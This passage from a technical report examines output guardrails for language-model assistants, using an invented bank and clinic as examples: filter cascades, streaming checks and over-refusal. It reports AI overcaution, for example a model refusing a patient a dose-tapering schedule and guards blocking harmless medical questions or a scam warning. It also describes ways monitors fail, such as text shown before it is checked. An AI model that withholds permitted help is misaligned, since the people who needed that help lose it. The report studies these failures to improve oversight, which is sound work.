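| Cost of change | Zha and colleagues: about 70 hours of experts' time to refine a set of rules, or $5 to $10 a cycle with a language model | Dou and colleagues: further training on 10 policy documents, without human labels | Lyu and colleagues: an edit to the text, though the judge then applied the new trigger differently from the hybrid in 36 conversations | Lyu and colleagues: a solver rechecks the rules in seconds, but a revision raised blocking from 6.0% to 16.0% |

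The figures come from different tests, so only those from the same source are directly comparable. Most of the hybrid column comes from one early design, and that design's latency would be lower if the questions ran in parallel on faster hardware.

### Flag if either flags, or only if both do

Filters that look for different things are simple to combine. A pattern for card numbers and a guard model for investment advice should each be able to stop a reply alone. *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) describes such a combination for health assistants: a word list, then a language model that applies the policy, then a final scan with fixed rules. In a small test, it stopped the sort of diet advice that Tessa gave.

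The choice is harder when two filters test for the same violations. Suppose the invented bank has filter A, which catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, and filter B, which catches 80% and wrongly flags 3%. If their errors are independent, a day's traffic looks like this:

| | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 300 | 995 | 23% |
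| B alone | 400 | 2,985 | 12% |
| Flag if either flags | 460 | 3,950 | 10% |
| Flag only if both flag | 240 | 30 | 89% |

If the filters are independent, the share of violations that both flag is the product of their separate shares, 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. The share that at least one flags is the sum of the separate shares minus the share that both flag, 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.48, or 92%. The second formula also holds if the filters are not independent, but then the bank has to measure the overlap. If B already catches every violation that A catches, flagging a reply when either filter does catches only 400 violations, the same as B alone, and A may add as many as 995 false alarms.

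*AgentTrust* (2026) tested this kind of combination on actions that AI agents tried to take, such as running commands. Adding an LLM judge to a set of rules, so that either could block an action, cut missed attacks to about a tenth. The false-positive rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0% on the developers' own test set and from 2.1% to 4.8% on an independent one. At the bank, the smaller rise would mean about 2,700 more false alarms a day.

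Running one filter before the other can save time without changing any verdict. If either filter can block a reply, the judge need not run on replies that the rules have already blocked. This saves little time at a bank, where nearly all replies are acceptable and pass the rules. In the example above, A flags 1,295 replies a day, so B would still have to check the other 98,705. If both filters must agree to block a reply, B need only check the 1,295 that A flags, an arrangement called a cascade.

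### A cascade at the invented bank

A cascade works best with a first stage that is fast and oversensitive. Suppose the bank's first stage takes 20 ms and flags 97% of violations and 7.5% of acceptable replies. The second stage, an LLM judge, takes 600 ms and checks only the flagged replies. It confirms the flag on 93% of the violations it checks and 10% of the acceptable replies.

| | Violations | Acceptable replies |
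|---|---|---|
| All replies | 500 | 99,500 |
| Flagged by stage one | 485 | 7,463 |
| Confirmed by stage two | 451 | 746 |

The cascade therefore catches about 90% of violations, with a false-positive rate of 0.75% and a precision of 38%. The single check in the report's first example caught almost the same number, 450, but raised 1,990 false alarms. Of the 49 violations the cascade misses, 15 never reach the judge and the judge clears the other 34. A better judge could recover only those 34 because, as *PGuard* points out, a cascade can't catch violations that its first stage misses.

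The judge runs on 7,948 replies a day instead of 100,000, which cuts its cost by 92%. The mean added delay is:

20 ms + 0.0795 × 600 ms ≈ 68 ms

The 68 ms figure is an average. About 92% of replies take 20 ms, and the rest go to the judge and take 620 ms, so the slowest 5% all take 620 ms. That is fine for the bank's chat, which has 2.3 seconds for checks, but not for its phone assistant, which has 0.15 seconds. On the phone, almost all the late answers would be acceptable ones that the first stage had wrongly flagged.

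### When both stages make the same mistakes

The judge's rates in this example apply only to replies that the first stage has flagged. The bank can't measure them by testing the judge on random replies, because the judge may wrongly flag the same good replies as the classifier. If the judge confirmed 50% of the false alarms instead of 10%, the cascade would raise about 3,730 false alarms a day.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared fast, classifier-like models with LLM judges on 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. They found strong overlap in the models' errors. When Jev, one of the fast models, was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. A cascade from a fast model to an LLM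 judge was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The cascade did save money, because the judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev.

Broyde and Joshi, by contrast, found no shared errors between their trained classifier and their judge. But the classifier was wrong on only 11 of 1,000 texts and the judge on eight. If those errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be about 0.09, so finding none is unsurprising unless the overlap is strong. The violations in their study were also synthetic, and each cleanly broke one rule. Deciding whether a reply amounts to investment advice is more like the human judgments that Rao and Callison-Burch studied, so a bank should expect some shared errors.

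A larger model reading the same text may therefore add little, and different evidence should help more. The text match in the Irvine study was useful because it didn't depend on the judge's reading of the reply. At the bank, the second stage could look up the account terms or earlier messages, which a fast first stage may not have had time to process.

A second stage can also lower accuracy by flagging violations more often than they occur. When SF Express sent the cases its rules couldn't settle to Claude Opus 4.6 instead of approving them, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.3 points on three sets of cases, because the model rejected too many appeals when about three quarters deserved approval. A model with the same bias could do similar damage at a bank where 99.5% of replies are acceptable.

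### Letting the first stage block some replies

In a simple cascade, the judge can overrule the first stage even when the first stage scored a reply as almost certainly a violation, which can lower recall. Broyde and Joshi's classifier missed nine of 500 violations, and their judge missed seven. When the classifier passed everything with a score below 0.5 and sent the rest to the judge, the cascade missed all 16, so its recall was 96.8%, lower than that of either one alone.

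Using two thresholds worked better. The software passed texts scoring below 0.2, blocked those scoring 0.8 or more, and sent only the uncertain ones in between to the judge. This cascade missed three violations, for a recall of 99.4%, and raised no false alarms. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) similarly recommends using a small model for routine traffic and a large one for uncertain cases, partly because large guard models are still better at judging replies.

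Using two thresholds also cut the share of texts sent to the judge from 49.3% to 1.9%, but mainly because half of the test texts were violations. At the invented bank's base rate, the reduction would be much smaller, from about 890 replies a day to about 610.

There were no false alarms in 500 acceptable texts, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%. At the bank, that rate would mean flagging about 700 good replies a day, and the classifier alone would block some of them. The bank could immediately block only violations that software can confirm from the bank's records, such as another customer's account number, and send everything else the first stage flags to the judge.

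## Checking a reply while it is still being written

Most of the checks described so far, including the cascade, need a finished reply. But many chat assistants stream their replies, showing each word as the model generates it, so that customers can start reading almost at once. Customers therefore see the beginning of a reply before any check can assess the whole. Suppose the invented bank's assistant begins "You can withdraw early at no charge". This may be false if the sentence ends there but true if it continues "in the first 14 days". The bank has to decide how much text to hold back while it checks.

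### Four ways to release text

The safest method is to hold the whole reply until the check has passed it. OpenAI's guardrail software does this by default, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends it for uses where compliance is critical. The customer waits for the model to generate the entire reply, and then for the check.

A firm can also have its software pause the model after each short chunk of text, such as a sentence, while it checks that chunk. If the chunk passes, the software releases it and lets the model continue.

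Generating the next chunk while the guard checks the previous one avoids the pauses and keeps the customer about one chunk behind the model. Amazon's Bedrock service, in its default mode, also releases text only after scanning it, one or more chunks at a time. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says this adds some delay but is the more accurate of the service's two modes.

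Finally, the software can show each word as soon as it is generated, run the check in the background, and retract the text if the check finds a violation. The blog post *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) calls this the common default. It quotes OpenAI's warning that violating content "may briefly appear", and argues that this is long enough for someone to read a leaked phone number or act on a wrong medical claim.

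Offending text may stay on the screen for more than a moment. Microsoft's Azure service has an asynchronous filter that lets text appear before checking is complete, and in *Content streaming* Microsoft promises a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, more than the invented bank's typical 200-token reply. A customer could therefore read a false statement and the rest of the reply before the filter reacted. Microsoft acknowledged the loss of safety when it announced the feature. A bank that retracts a false statement about a charge has still made it, though retracting it is better than leaving it on the screen.

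These methods can be combined. *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, a proposal for the website software Drupal, would let text stream until it matches a start pattern. The software would then hold the text until it matches a stop pattern, check the held part, and release, replace or rewrite it. The bank could start holding text at the word "charge" and stop at the end of the sentence. But "It costs nothing to withdraw early" would stream through unchecked, because a start pattern has the same weaknesses as any other word list.

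### How long the customer waits

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the delays from three of these methods. They replayed stored replies as if a model were generating them. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and their guard model, also called SentGuard, averaged 36 ms per check.

Let *N* be the number of tokens in the reply, *M* the number of chunks, *D* the time for one check and *v* the model's speed in tokens per second. Compared with generation without any check, each method adds:

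- Hold the whole reply: *D*
- Pause after each chunk: *M* × *D*
- Overlap: (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *N*/(*Mv*)) + *D*

In the last formula, *N*/(*Mv*) is the time the model takes to generate one chunk. If the check is faster than that, it finishes before the next chunk is ready and adds no delay. Only the final check always adds its full time, because no text is left to generate while it runs.

Pausing for each of the 16 checks, at 36 ms a check, added 576 ms. Overlapping the checks with generation added only 36 ms at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because the model took at least 62.5 ms to generate each chunk, longer than a check. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk took slightly less time to generate than to check, so overlapping added just over 100 ms.

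These totals don't show when the customer sees the first text. At 40 tokens a second, a 10-token chunk takes 0.25 seconds and the full reply takes 4 seconds. Leaving out the time before the model starts generating, the waits are:

| Method | First text | Complete reply | Text shown before its check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply | 4.04 s | 4.04 s | None |
| Pause after each chunk | 0.29 s | 4.58 s | None |
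| Overlap | 0.29 s | 4.04 s | None |
| Show at once and retract | 0.03 s | 4.00 s | All of it |

Overlapping shows the first text 3.75 seconds sooner than holding the whole reply, and both finish at the same time. It requires 16 checks per reply instead of one, or 1.6 million a day for 100,000 replies of this length. Stopping bad replies early saves some generation, but little at a bank where only one reply in 200 is a violation.

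Checking one chunk while the model generates the next hides the check's delay completely only if each chunk has at least *D* × *v* tokens (the check's duration times the generation speed). A 36 ms check at 40 tokens a second requires chunks of only two tokens. At the invented bank, whose model generates 50 tokens a second, an LLM judge that takes 2 seconds would need 100-token chunks. In the bank's chat budget, the model's first token comes after 1.7 seconds, so the first half of a 200-token reply would appear after 5.7 seconds and the rest after 7.7 seconds. If the judge checked the whole reply at once, all of it would appear after 7.7 seconds. Checking in chunks would therefore let the customer start reading 2 seconds sooner, but the judge would have to assess the first half without the second.

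On a phone call, only the first sentence has to be checked quickly. A 20-token sentence has about 15 words and takes roughly 6 seconds to say, while the model can generate the next one in 0.4 seconds. That leaves several seconds to check each later sentence, enough even for an LLM judge. This applies only to staged voice systems. Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard only on text and point out that harmful content in audio may have no clear sentence boundaries.

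### How Nvidia's toolkit buffers chunks

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can hold the whole reply for checking or check it in chunks. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes the second option, in which the software collects 200 tokens in a buffer and checks them with 50 carried over from the previous chunk. Chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give the check more context, which helps it detect problems such as made-up statements. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but make it easier to miss a violation that spans two chunks.

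With these settings, the invented bank's 200-token reply fits into a single chunk. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* lists a setting called `stream_first`, on by default, that sends tokens to the customer's screen before the check runs, so she would read the whole reply before its only check. If the check found a problem, the toolkit would send an error message, and the bank's own software would have to deal with the text already on the screen. If the software waited for the check instead, the customer would receive the entire reply at once, as she would without streaming.

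Nvidia's post suggests that financial institutions could use streaming mode to block unauthorised advice, but its example configuration has `stream_first` turned on. A bank that copied the example would show customers the advice before blocking it. To block the advice before customers read it, the bank would have to turn `stream_first` off and use a much smaller chunk size.

Small chunks can leave out context that changes what a sentence means. Amazon's interface for AI agents applies its guardrail every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). That is about nine words, so a chunk can easily end just before an "unless".

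### How SentGuard works and how much it catches

SentGuard is a guard model with 4 billion parameters. At the end of each chunk, it receives the user's message and the whole reply so far, and outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". In the main tests, "uncertain" also counted as a flag. Because each check covers the reply from the start, SentGuard can catch a violation that builds up over several chunks, which a 50-token overlap might miss.

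The chunks are shorter than most sentences because the software cuts the text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. It does this even inside numbers, so "The fee is 1.5% of the limit" becomes "The fee is 1." and "5% of the limit". A bank would need to divide the text in a way that keeps numbers whole, so that its check receives the full fee.

The model learns from its training data when to change its verdict. Yu and colleagues started with about 9,000 full conversations and cut the replies short at various points to make about 53,000 partial ones. They found the first sentence with unsafe content in each unsafe reply, then labelled versions that ended before it as safe and versions that ended soon after it as unsafe. On WildGuardTest, a public safety test, a model trained on both full and partial replies flagged 88.7% of unsafe replies within two chunks,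 compared with 61.3% for a version trained only on full replies.

The researchers compared SentGuard with other guards on five sets of replies. The table gives averages over the five.

| Guard | Unsafe replies flagged within two chunks | Safe replies flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.7% | 22.9% |
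| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% |

SentGuard flagged the most unsafe replies and raised the fewest false alarms. The only other guard in the table built for partial replies was Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised slightly fewer false alarms than Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, but Gemini was the slowest to flag unsafe replies. SentGuard's developers made one of the five test sets in the same way as its training data, which gave it an advantage on that set. Its false-positive rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF.

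The detection figures are less impressive than they look because a flag on an unsafe reply counts as a success even if the harmful part comes much later. A guard that simply reacted to suspicious questions would therefore score well. SentGuard flagged 80% of unsafe replies after the first chunk, usually about 10 tokens. Few replies can do much harm in 10 tokens, so SentGuard was probably responding largely to the question and to an opening that showed the assistant was about to comply. A bank's violations seldom come with such early signs. For example, a reply that steers a customer into the share fund may begin with three sentences of accurate information about savings.

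### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A streaming check can wrongly stop a good reply at any of its chunks. Suppose a check wrongly flags 2% of acceptable text each time it runs. If its errors were independent, the chance that it would flag an acceptable reply at least once in 16 checks would be:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 27.6%

If errors at each chunk were independent, false alarms at the invented bank would rise from 1,990 to about 27,500 a day. The real increase would be smaller, because each check includes the earlier text and tends to give the same result on it. With independent errors, keeping the whole-reply rate at SentGuard's 7.41% would require a false-alarm rate of only about 0.5% per chunk. Even 7.41% would mean about 7,400 false alarms a day, although the rate should be lower on ordinary banking questions than on safety tests.

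The other cause is missing context. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that contains the words "how to overdose". A guard may stop it at "overdose", although the reply goes on to discuss how to prevent an overdose. At the bank, a guard might stop a fraud warning after "Move your money to a safe account today", before it continues "is what a fraudster will tell you".

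*FreoStream* describes a way to reduce such errors. When a small guard model flags a token, a second version of the same model predicts how the reply will continue, reasons about the likely full reply, and gives its own verdict. The software stops the reply only if both versions flag it. This reduced over-refusal on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests from 28.4% to 7.2% with GPT-4o as the assistant, and from 19.4% to 9.4% with DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model.

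The assistant keeps generating while the second version reasons, so a bank would have to hold back the text from the flagged word onwards. Otherwise the customer could read a violation before the check finished. The second version also has to guess how the reply will continue, and if it wrongly predicts a risk warning, it will clear a reply that should have failed.

### Detectors that score every token

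Qwen3Guard-Stream, the guard that *FreoStream* builds on, scores each token as it arrives. It is a separate language model with added classifiers that the firm has to run alongside the assistant. Other detectors reuse the assistant's own activations, so they are very fast, but a bank that rents its model usually can't use them.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, attached a detector with 20 million parameters to the model that writes the reply. The detector updates a running summary of the evidence after each token, which adds about 0.42 ms per token. The researchers measured F1 with only the last token's score deciding, then with any token able to stop the reply. On replies to one set of prompts, this change lowered F1 from 0.585 to 0.331 for an older detector, ShieldHead, but only from 0.846 to 0.833 for Kelp.

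Much of this stability comes from Kelp's training, which penalises scores that jump up and down or fall after rising. Without that penalty, Kelp's F1 was 0.843 when only the score at the last token counted, but 0.509 when the score at any token could stop the reply. A firm choosing a detector for streaming should ask for results in which any token can stop the reply, because results from the last token alone may be much too optimistic.

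Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, avoided training on labelled tokens altogether. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They gave each feature *j* a score based on how differently it behaves in unsafe and safe texts:

*s*ⱼ = (mean in unsafe texts − mean in safe texts) / (standard deviation in unsafe texts + standard deviation in safe texts)

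The detector keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. At each token, it multiplies each feature's strength by its score, adds the results, and stops the reply if the total exceeds a threshold.

The researchers also compared where detectors fired with where people marked the start of harmful content in 300 replies. Qwen3Guard-Stream and another trained detector tended to fire before that point, while NExT-Guard's timing was close to the human labels. This supports the suspicion that detectors sometimes fire early because they react to isolated words.

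NExT-Guard's accuracy is much less certain. On three sets of replies, its average F1 was 0.843, compared with 0.770 for the best rival that worked on partial text. But its whole lead came from one set, Safe-RLHF; it matched that rival on another and did worse on the third. Later in 2026, *PGuard*, which presents a competing detector, reported new tests of both methods. NExT-Guard scored 0.634 on eight sets of replies, against 0.830 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and also scored lower on Safe-RLHF. It wrongly flagged 44% of replies on two tests of over-refusal. PGuard's developers had an interest in the outcome, ran NExT-Guard on a general model instead of a guard model, and had to set its threshold themselves, so the comparison may be unfair to it. Still, a bank shouldn't rely on the original figures without running its own test.

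PGuard also reads the activations of the model writing the reply. In the classification tests it gave a score every 10 tokens, and its best version had an F1 of 0.860 on the same eight sets. Qwen3Guard-Gen, which waits for the complete reply, had an F1 of 0.866, so a detector that works during generation can score almost as well as one that works afterwards. On a 122-billion-parameter model, PGuard reduced the number of tokens generated per second by at most 2.3%.

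Memory helped PGuard as it had helped Kelp. With the same underlying model, a version that judged each position separately had an F1 of 0.795, against 0.860 for the best version that kept a running summary. High scores also lasted longer with memory. Of the replies flagged by versions that used moving averages of earlier activations, about 93% had scores above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row, compared with 60% to 69% for versions without memory. A bank could reduce false alarms by stopping a reply only after several high scores in a row, but it would then have to hold back more text.

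Of the unsafe replies that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. As with SentGuard, this is probably because the test replies show early on that the assistant is complying with a harmful request. PGuard also needs new training for each model it protects, so a bank that changed its assistant's model would have to train and test the detector again.

### Which duties a check can judge early

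None of these tests measured how well a detector applies a regulated firm's policy. SentGuard's eight categories cover general harms such as violence, self-harm and leaked personal data. PGuard's list of risks includes unqualified financial, medical and legal advice, but the paper gives no separate results for them. Training data for such subjects would also be expensive. Fang and colleagues consider labelling individual tokens especially impractical in law and medicine, because the boundary between acceptable and harmful text is subtle.

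Whether a check can judge a partial reply also depends on the duty it enforces. The examples here are invented; the last is set at the clinic in California and the others at the bank.

| Duty | Reply | When a check can decide |
|---|---|---|
| No promise of a gain | "This fund will double your money." | At the end of the sentence |
| No leak of another customer's data | Another customer's account number | When the number is complete |
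| Correct charge | "Closing early costs 90 days' interest." | At the end of the sentence, with the account terms |
| No personal recommendation | "You won't need this money for 20 years. Shares have often beaten cash over that long. Our share fund would be the natural choice." | At the third sentence, with the earlier text and messages |
| Annual rate with a loan quote | "Your loan would cost £212 a month." | At the end of the reply, because the rate may come later |
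| Fair account of risk | "The share fund has grown in seven of the past ten years." | At the end of the reply, because the warning may come last |
| Emergency advice | "Chest pain can have many causes." | At the end of the reply, because the instruction to call 911 may come later |

The first four duties forbid something. Once a reply contains another customer's account number, nothing added later can make it acceptable, so the software can stop the reply there. Checking each sentence alone might miss how the personal recommendation depends on the customer's circumstances. Checking all the text so far could hold back the third sentence, and the two sentences the customer had already read would do little harm by themselves.

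The last three duties require the reply to include something. A reply about the share fund may be misleading if it never mentions that the customer could lose money, but the first sentence alone doesn't show whether that warning will come later. If the check flags the missing warning at once, it stops every good reply that gives the warning later. If it waits, the customer may read about seven good years and close the window before the warning appears.

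Kelp's training would make this worse because it penalises a falling score, on the assumption that text starts harmless and stays harmful once it becomes harmful. That assumption holds for a leaked account number, but the risk in a reply about the share fund should fall when the warning appears.

The bank and the clinic could avoid part of the problem by changing the order of their replies. If the bank's policy requires the annual rate in the same sentence as the monthly payment, the software can check for it at the end of that sentence. If the clinic's policy requires replies to open with "Call 911 now" whenever a patient describes a possible emergency, the software can check for those words after the first chunk. Customers also benefit from seeing the most important information first. The clinic's software still has to detect the emergency from the patient's message.

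Some duties can only be checked against the whole reply. The Consumer Duty's guidance discourages unnecessary disclaimers and too much information, and a check can't judge the length or balance of an unfinished reply. The bank could hold replies about loans and investments until they had been checked in full, and check the rest as they were being written. If those two subjects made up 10% of its traffic, 90,000 customers a day would still start seeing their replies before they were complete.

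To do this, the software must identify the subject before releasing any text. A call to the loan calculator is a reliable sign that the reply will be about loans, but "Where should I put my savings?" could lead to a reply about savings accounts or shares. When the subject is unclear, the software could stream the reply until it mentions an investment, then hold back everything from that sentence on until the LLM judge has assessed the complete reply.

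## What the customer gets when a check fires or fails

When a check flags a reply, the software has to give the customer something else. The invented bank's original check, which has a recall of 90%, flags 2,440 replies a day, and about four in five of those are acceptable. Most customers who get a replacement would therefore have gotten an acceptable answer without the check, so the replacement has to be useful to them too.

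### Six ways to replace a flagged reply

The delays here are estimates for the invented bank's chat.

| Action | When it suits | Added delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a detail | The reply contains personal data it doesn't need | Milliseconds | The remaining text misleads |
| Add a required sentence | A rate or notice is missing | Milliseconds | The sentence doesn't cure the fault |
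| Generate again with the fault named | The question has a good answer, but the model phrased it badly | About 6.5 s | The new draft has a fault that the check misses |
| Substitute an approved answer | The question is common | Milliseconds | The answer fits a different question |
| Pass the customer to a person | The case needs judgment or urgent action | A minute to a day | Nobody is free |
| Refuse | The request is harmful, or the customer isn't entitled to the answer | Milliseconds | The customer gets no help |

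Removing text is safest for details such as a stray account number. Suppose a reply reads "You can withdraw early. The charge is 90 days' interest", but the customer's terms set it at 180. Deleting the second sentence would remove the error but also hide the charge, so the software should instead insert the correct figure from the customer's record.

Adding a sentence works when the only problem is that the sentence is missing, as with a loan quote that lacks the annual rate. Adding a risk warning to "The share fund would suit you" leaves the recommendation in place. After either kind of edit, the software should rerun the checks on the new text.

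The bank's model takes 4.5 seconds to generate a new answer and the checks take another 2.0, so the customer waits about 14 seconds in all. Telling the model what was wrong with its draft helps, but not always enough. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models on 171 questions from patients. The instructions named errors that earlier models had made, such as assuming facts about the patient's condition. This improved the answers, but the models still made errors on 36% to 59% of questions on average. A bank can name the fault in a single draft, which should be easier to correct than a general tendency.

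Each new draft is also another chance for a violation to reach the customer. Suppose the bank generates a new draft after each of the 450 violations it catches in a day, and half of those drafts are violations too. The check would miss 10% of these, or about 22, on top of the 50 it missed the first time. With up to three new drafts per question, the extra misses would rise to about 37. For most questions, it is probably better to try one new draft and send an approved answer if the check blocks that draft too.

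None of these actions fully repairs a reply that the customer has already seen, because she can still remember the text after it is removed from the screen.

### CareGuardAI

Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, describe a system that rewrites failing replies to patients' questions. It works in four steps:

1. A small model sorts the question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If important details are missing, it can ask the patient multiple-choice questions. Rules then turn the result into instructions, such as "do not prescribe".
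2. GPT-4o-mini writes a reply under those instructions.
3. Two copies of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, score the reply from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and the other for invented or illogical claims.
4. The software releases the reply if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it sends the scorers' objections back to GPT-4o-mini, up to three times, and then replaces the reply with advice to see a professional.

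The paper's pseudocode is less clear about the last step. It returns the final failing reply and routes the case to "fallback or escalation". A developer who implemented only the return would send the patient the failed reply.

The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and tested each version on 200 medical questions from a set designed to test for invented claims.

| Version | Acceptable on both scores | Rewritten | Blocked |
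|---|---|---|---|
| No question sorting | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| No scorer for invention | 58.0% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| No scorer for clinical danger | 98.0% | 60.5% | 0.5% |
| Full system | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The full system rewrote one reply in 200. Across the paper's three test sets, it rewrote about seven of 1,116, far too few to show how well rewriting works. The version without question sorting blocked 61% of replies without trying to rewrite them, which may partly explain its poor result.

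The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The version without the clinical danger scorer rewrote 60.5% of replies for suspected invention. The full system uses the same invention scorer and limit, and can also rewrite replies for clinical danger, so it should have rewritten at least as many. It rewrote almost none, and Nasarian and colleagues don't explain why.

The 99.5% is a weak measure of safety because it comes from the system's own scorers, and no clinician checked the replies. When the researchers tested the scorer that detects invented content on answers known to be true or false, its AUROC was 0.77 and its F1 was 0.785. If half the answers were false, flagging every answer as false would have given an F1 of 0.67. Rewriting a reply until it passes such a scorer may remove the fault, or only the signs of it that the scorer detects.

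A reply can also score well by containing very little. In one example, a parent asks what to give a child with a temperature of 101°F. The draft gives doses of two medicines without knowing the child's age or weight, which is dangerous. The released version calls high fever "concerning", recommends seeing a professional and adds that over-the-counter medicines may help. It is safer than the draft, but the parent still doesn't know which signs mean the child needs care tonight. In other examples, the released version is clearly better than the draft, such as one that removes an invented explanation of migraines. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may send low-risk patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

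At 13.8 seconds per question on average, it would also miss the invented bank's 8-second target for a chat reply.

### Generating several drafts at once

A firm can save time by generating several drafts in parallel and sending one that passes the checks. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration* (Agaram Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes a system at eBay that does this when summarizing evidence in payment disputes, for example to show that a parcel arrived. Because these summaries are documents, nobody is waiting for them in a live chat.

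Each check *j* gives a draft *y* a score *g*ⱼ(*y*) between 0 and 1, and the software combines the scores using weights *w*ⱼ:

*C*(*y*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ(*y*) / Σ *w*ⱼ

The system generates a batch of drafts and stops as soon as the best one reaches a set threshold. A typical run makes five attempts within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance.

An average can hide a serious fault. If ten checks have equal weight and a draft passes nine but leaks a card number, it scores 90%. A bank that used this method should block any draft that fails certain checks, whatever its average. It should also decide what happens when time runs out. In one of the paper's diagrams, low-scoring drafts go to a person, but the published algorithm returns the best draft so far, even if it falls below the threshold.

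eBay won 45.7% of the 659 disputes that used the new summaries and 34.6% of 1,548 others. It didn't assign disputes to the two groups at random, and for fraud disputes the difference was small enough to be chance. Agaram Sundar and Morabia also don't compare several drafts with one, so the result can't show whether the extra drafts helped.

### How often checks and models withhold good answers

Over-refusal, or withholding acceptable replies, looks rare on exam-style questions. In *TRIDENT* (2025), models wrongly refused fewer than 1.2% of 2,000 ordinary questions in each of finance, medicine and law. *HealMed* (2026), which counted only outright refusals with no useful content, found rates from zero to 0.44% for four models on medical questions. GPT-4o refused more often in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2.0%), so a clinic whose patients speak several languages should measure refusals in each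 language.

Separate guards can be stricter than the models they protect. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested four guards on 1,000 harmless clinical questions and 1,100 dangerous ones. Three caught roughly 95% or more of the dangerous questions but blocked 3.8% to 7.4% of the harmless ones. The fourth, OpenAI's moderation service, blocked 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the dangerous ones.

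Guards can mistakenly block some of the questions that are most important to answer. Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*, reported that a public-health voice assistant could answer "Are vaccines safe?" but failed when callers asked whether vaccines cause autism. Microsoft's filter had rejected the question before the model could correct the claim. This is one developer's report about a filter on questions, but filters on replies can also misclassify denials of false claims.

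The best figures from banking are on how often an assistant declines to answer because it lacks information. *FinRAG-12B* compared models on 258 banking questions, some of which the supplied documents couldn't answer. GPT-4.1 replied "I don't know" to 20.2%, the specialised model to 12.0% and the model it was based on to 4.3%. A lower rate isn't necessarily better, because the model may be inventing answers, but refusals can also be wrong. In a test of training methods, a version of the specialised model declined 13.2% of questions and only 56% of those refusals were correct, so it withheld an available answer on about one question in 17.

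### The harm done by withholding

Suppose a customer of the invented bank writes that a caller has told him to move his savings to a "safe account". The assistant drafts a good reply: "This is a scam. Don't move your money to a safe account. Hang up and call the number on your card." A filter wrongly flags the words "move your money to a safe account" and blocks the reply. The customer receives "Sorry, I can't help with that" while the fraudster is still on the line, and may lose his savings as a result.

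The research on this kind of harm mostly concerns health. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 scenarios in which safety training might lead a model to withhold something a patient needs. In one, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days of pills left. Their psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, and their doctor won't prescribe the drug. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one all five times when a psychiatrist asked.

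Across the matched scenarios, models were 13.1 percentage points less likely to provide the most important help to a patient than to a doctor when that help conflicted with safety training. Other help showed no significant difference. The patient and doctor versions also differed in wording and clinical detail, so who was asking may not explain the whole gap.

A clinic might reasonably forbid its assistant from writing such a schedule. Even Gringras's reference answer treats a ten-day plan as an incomplete emergency measure. But Claude's refusals also warned the patient not to stop suddenly, listed signs that call for emergency care, and suggested where to get a temporary prescription. If an output check replaced the whole refusal with "I can't give medical advice", the patient would lose the warning about seizures.

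An LLM judge may not detect the loss. An evaluator following a detailed protocol found harm from missing information in 551 responses, but a judge with a simpler rubric gave 477 of them (86.6%) a perfect score for omissions. Two doctors using the same rubric as the judge agreed with the judge at least about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras therefore blames the rubric, which is lenient towards refusals that refer the patient elsewhere. A firm should write a separate test for its replacement messages that checks what the customer can do next.

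### Wording a refusal

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who had used language models for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user mentioned that a single drink now made him tired. He felt "infantilized" when the assistant told him it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. Another user felt she had done something shameful. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

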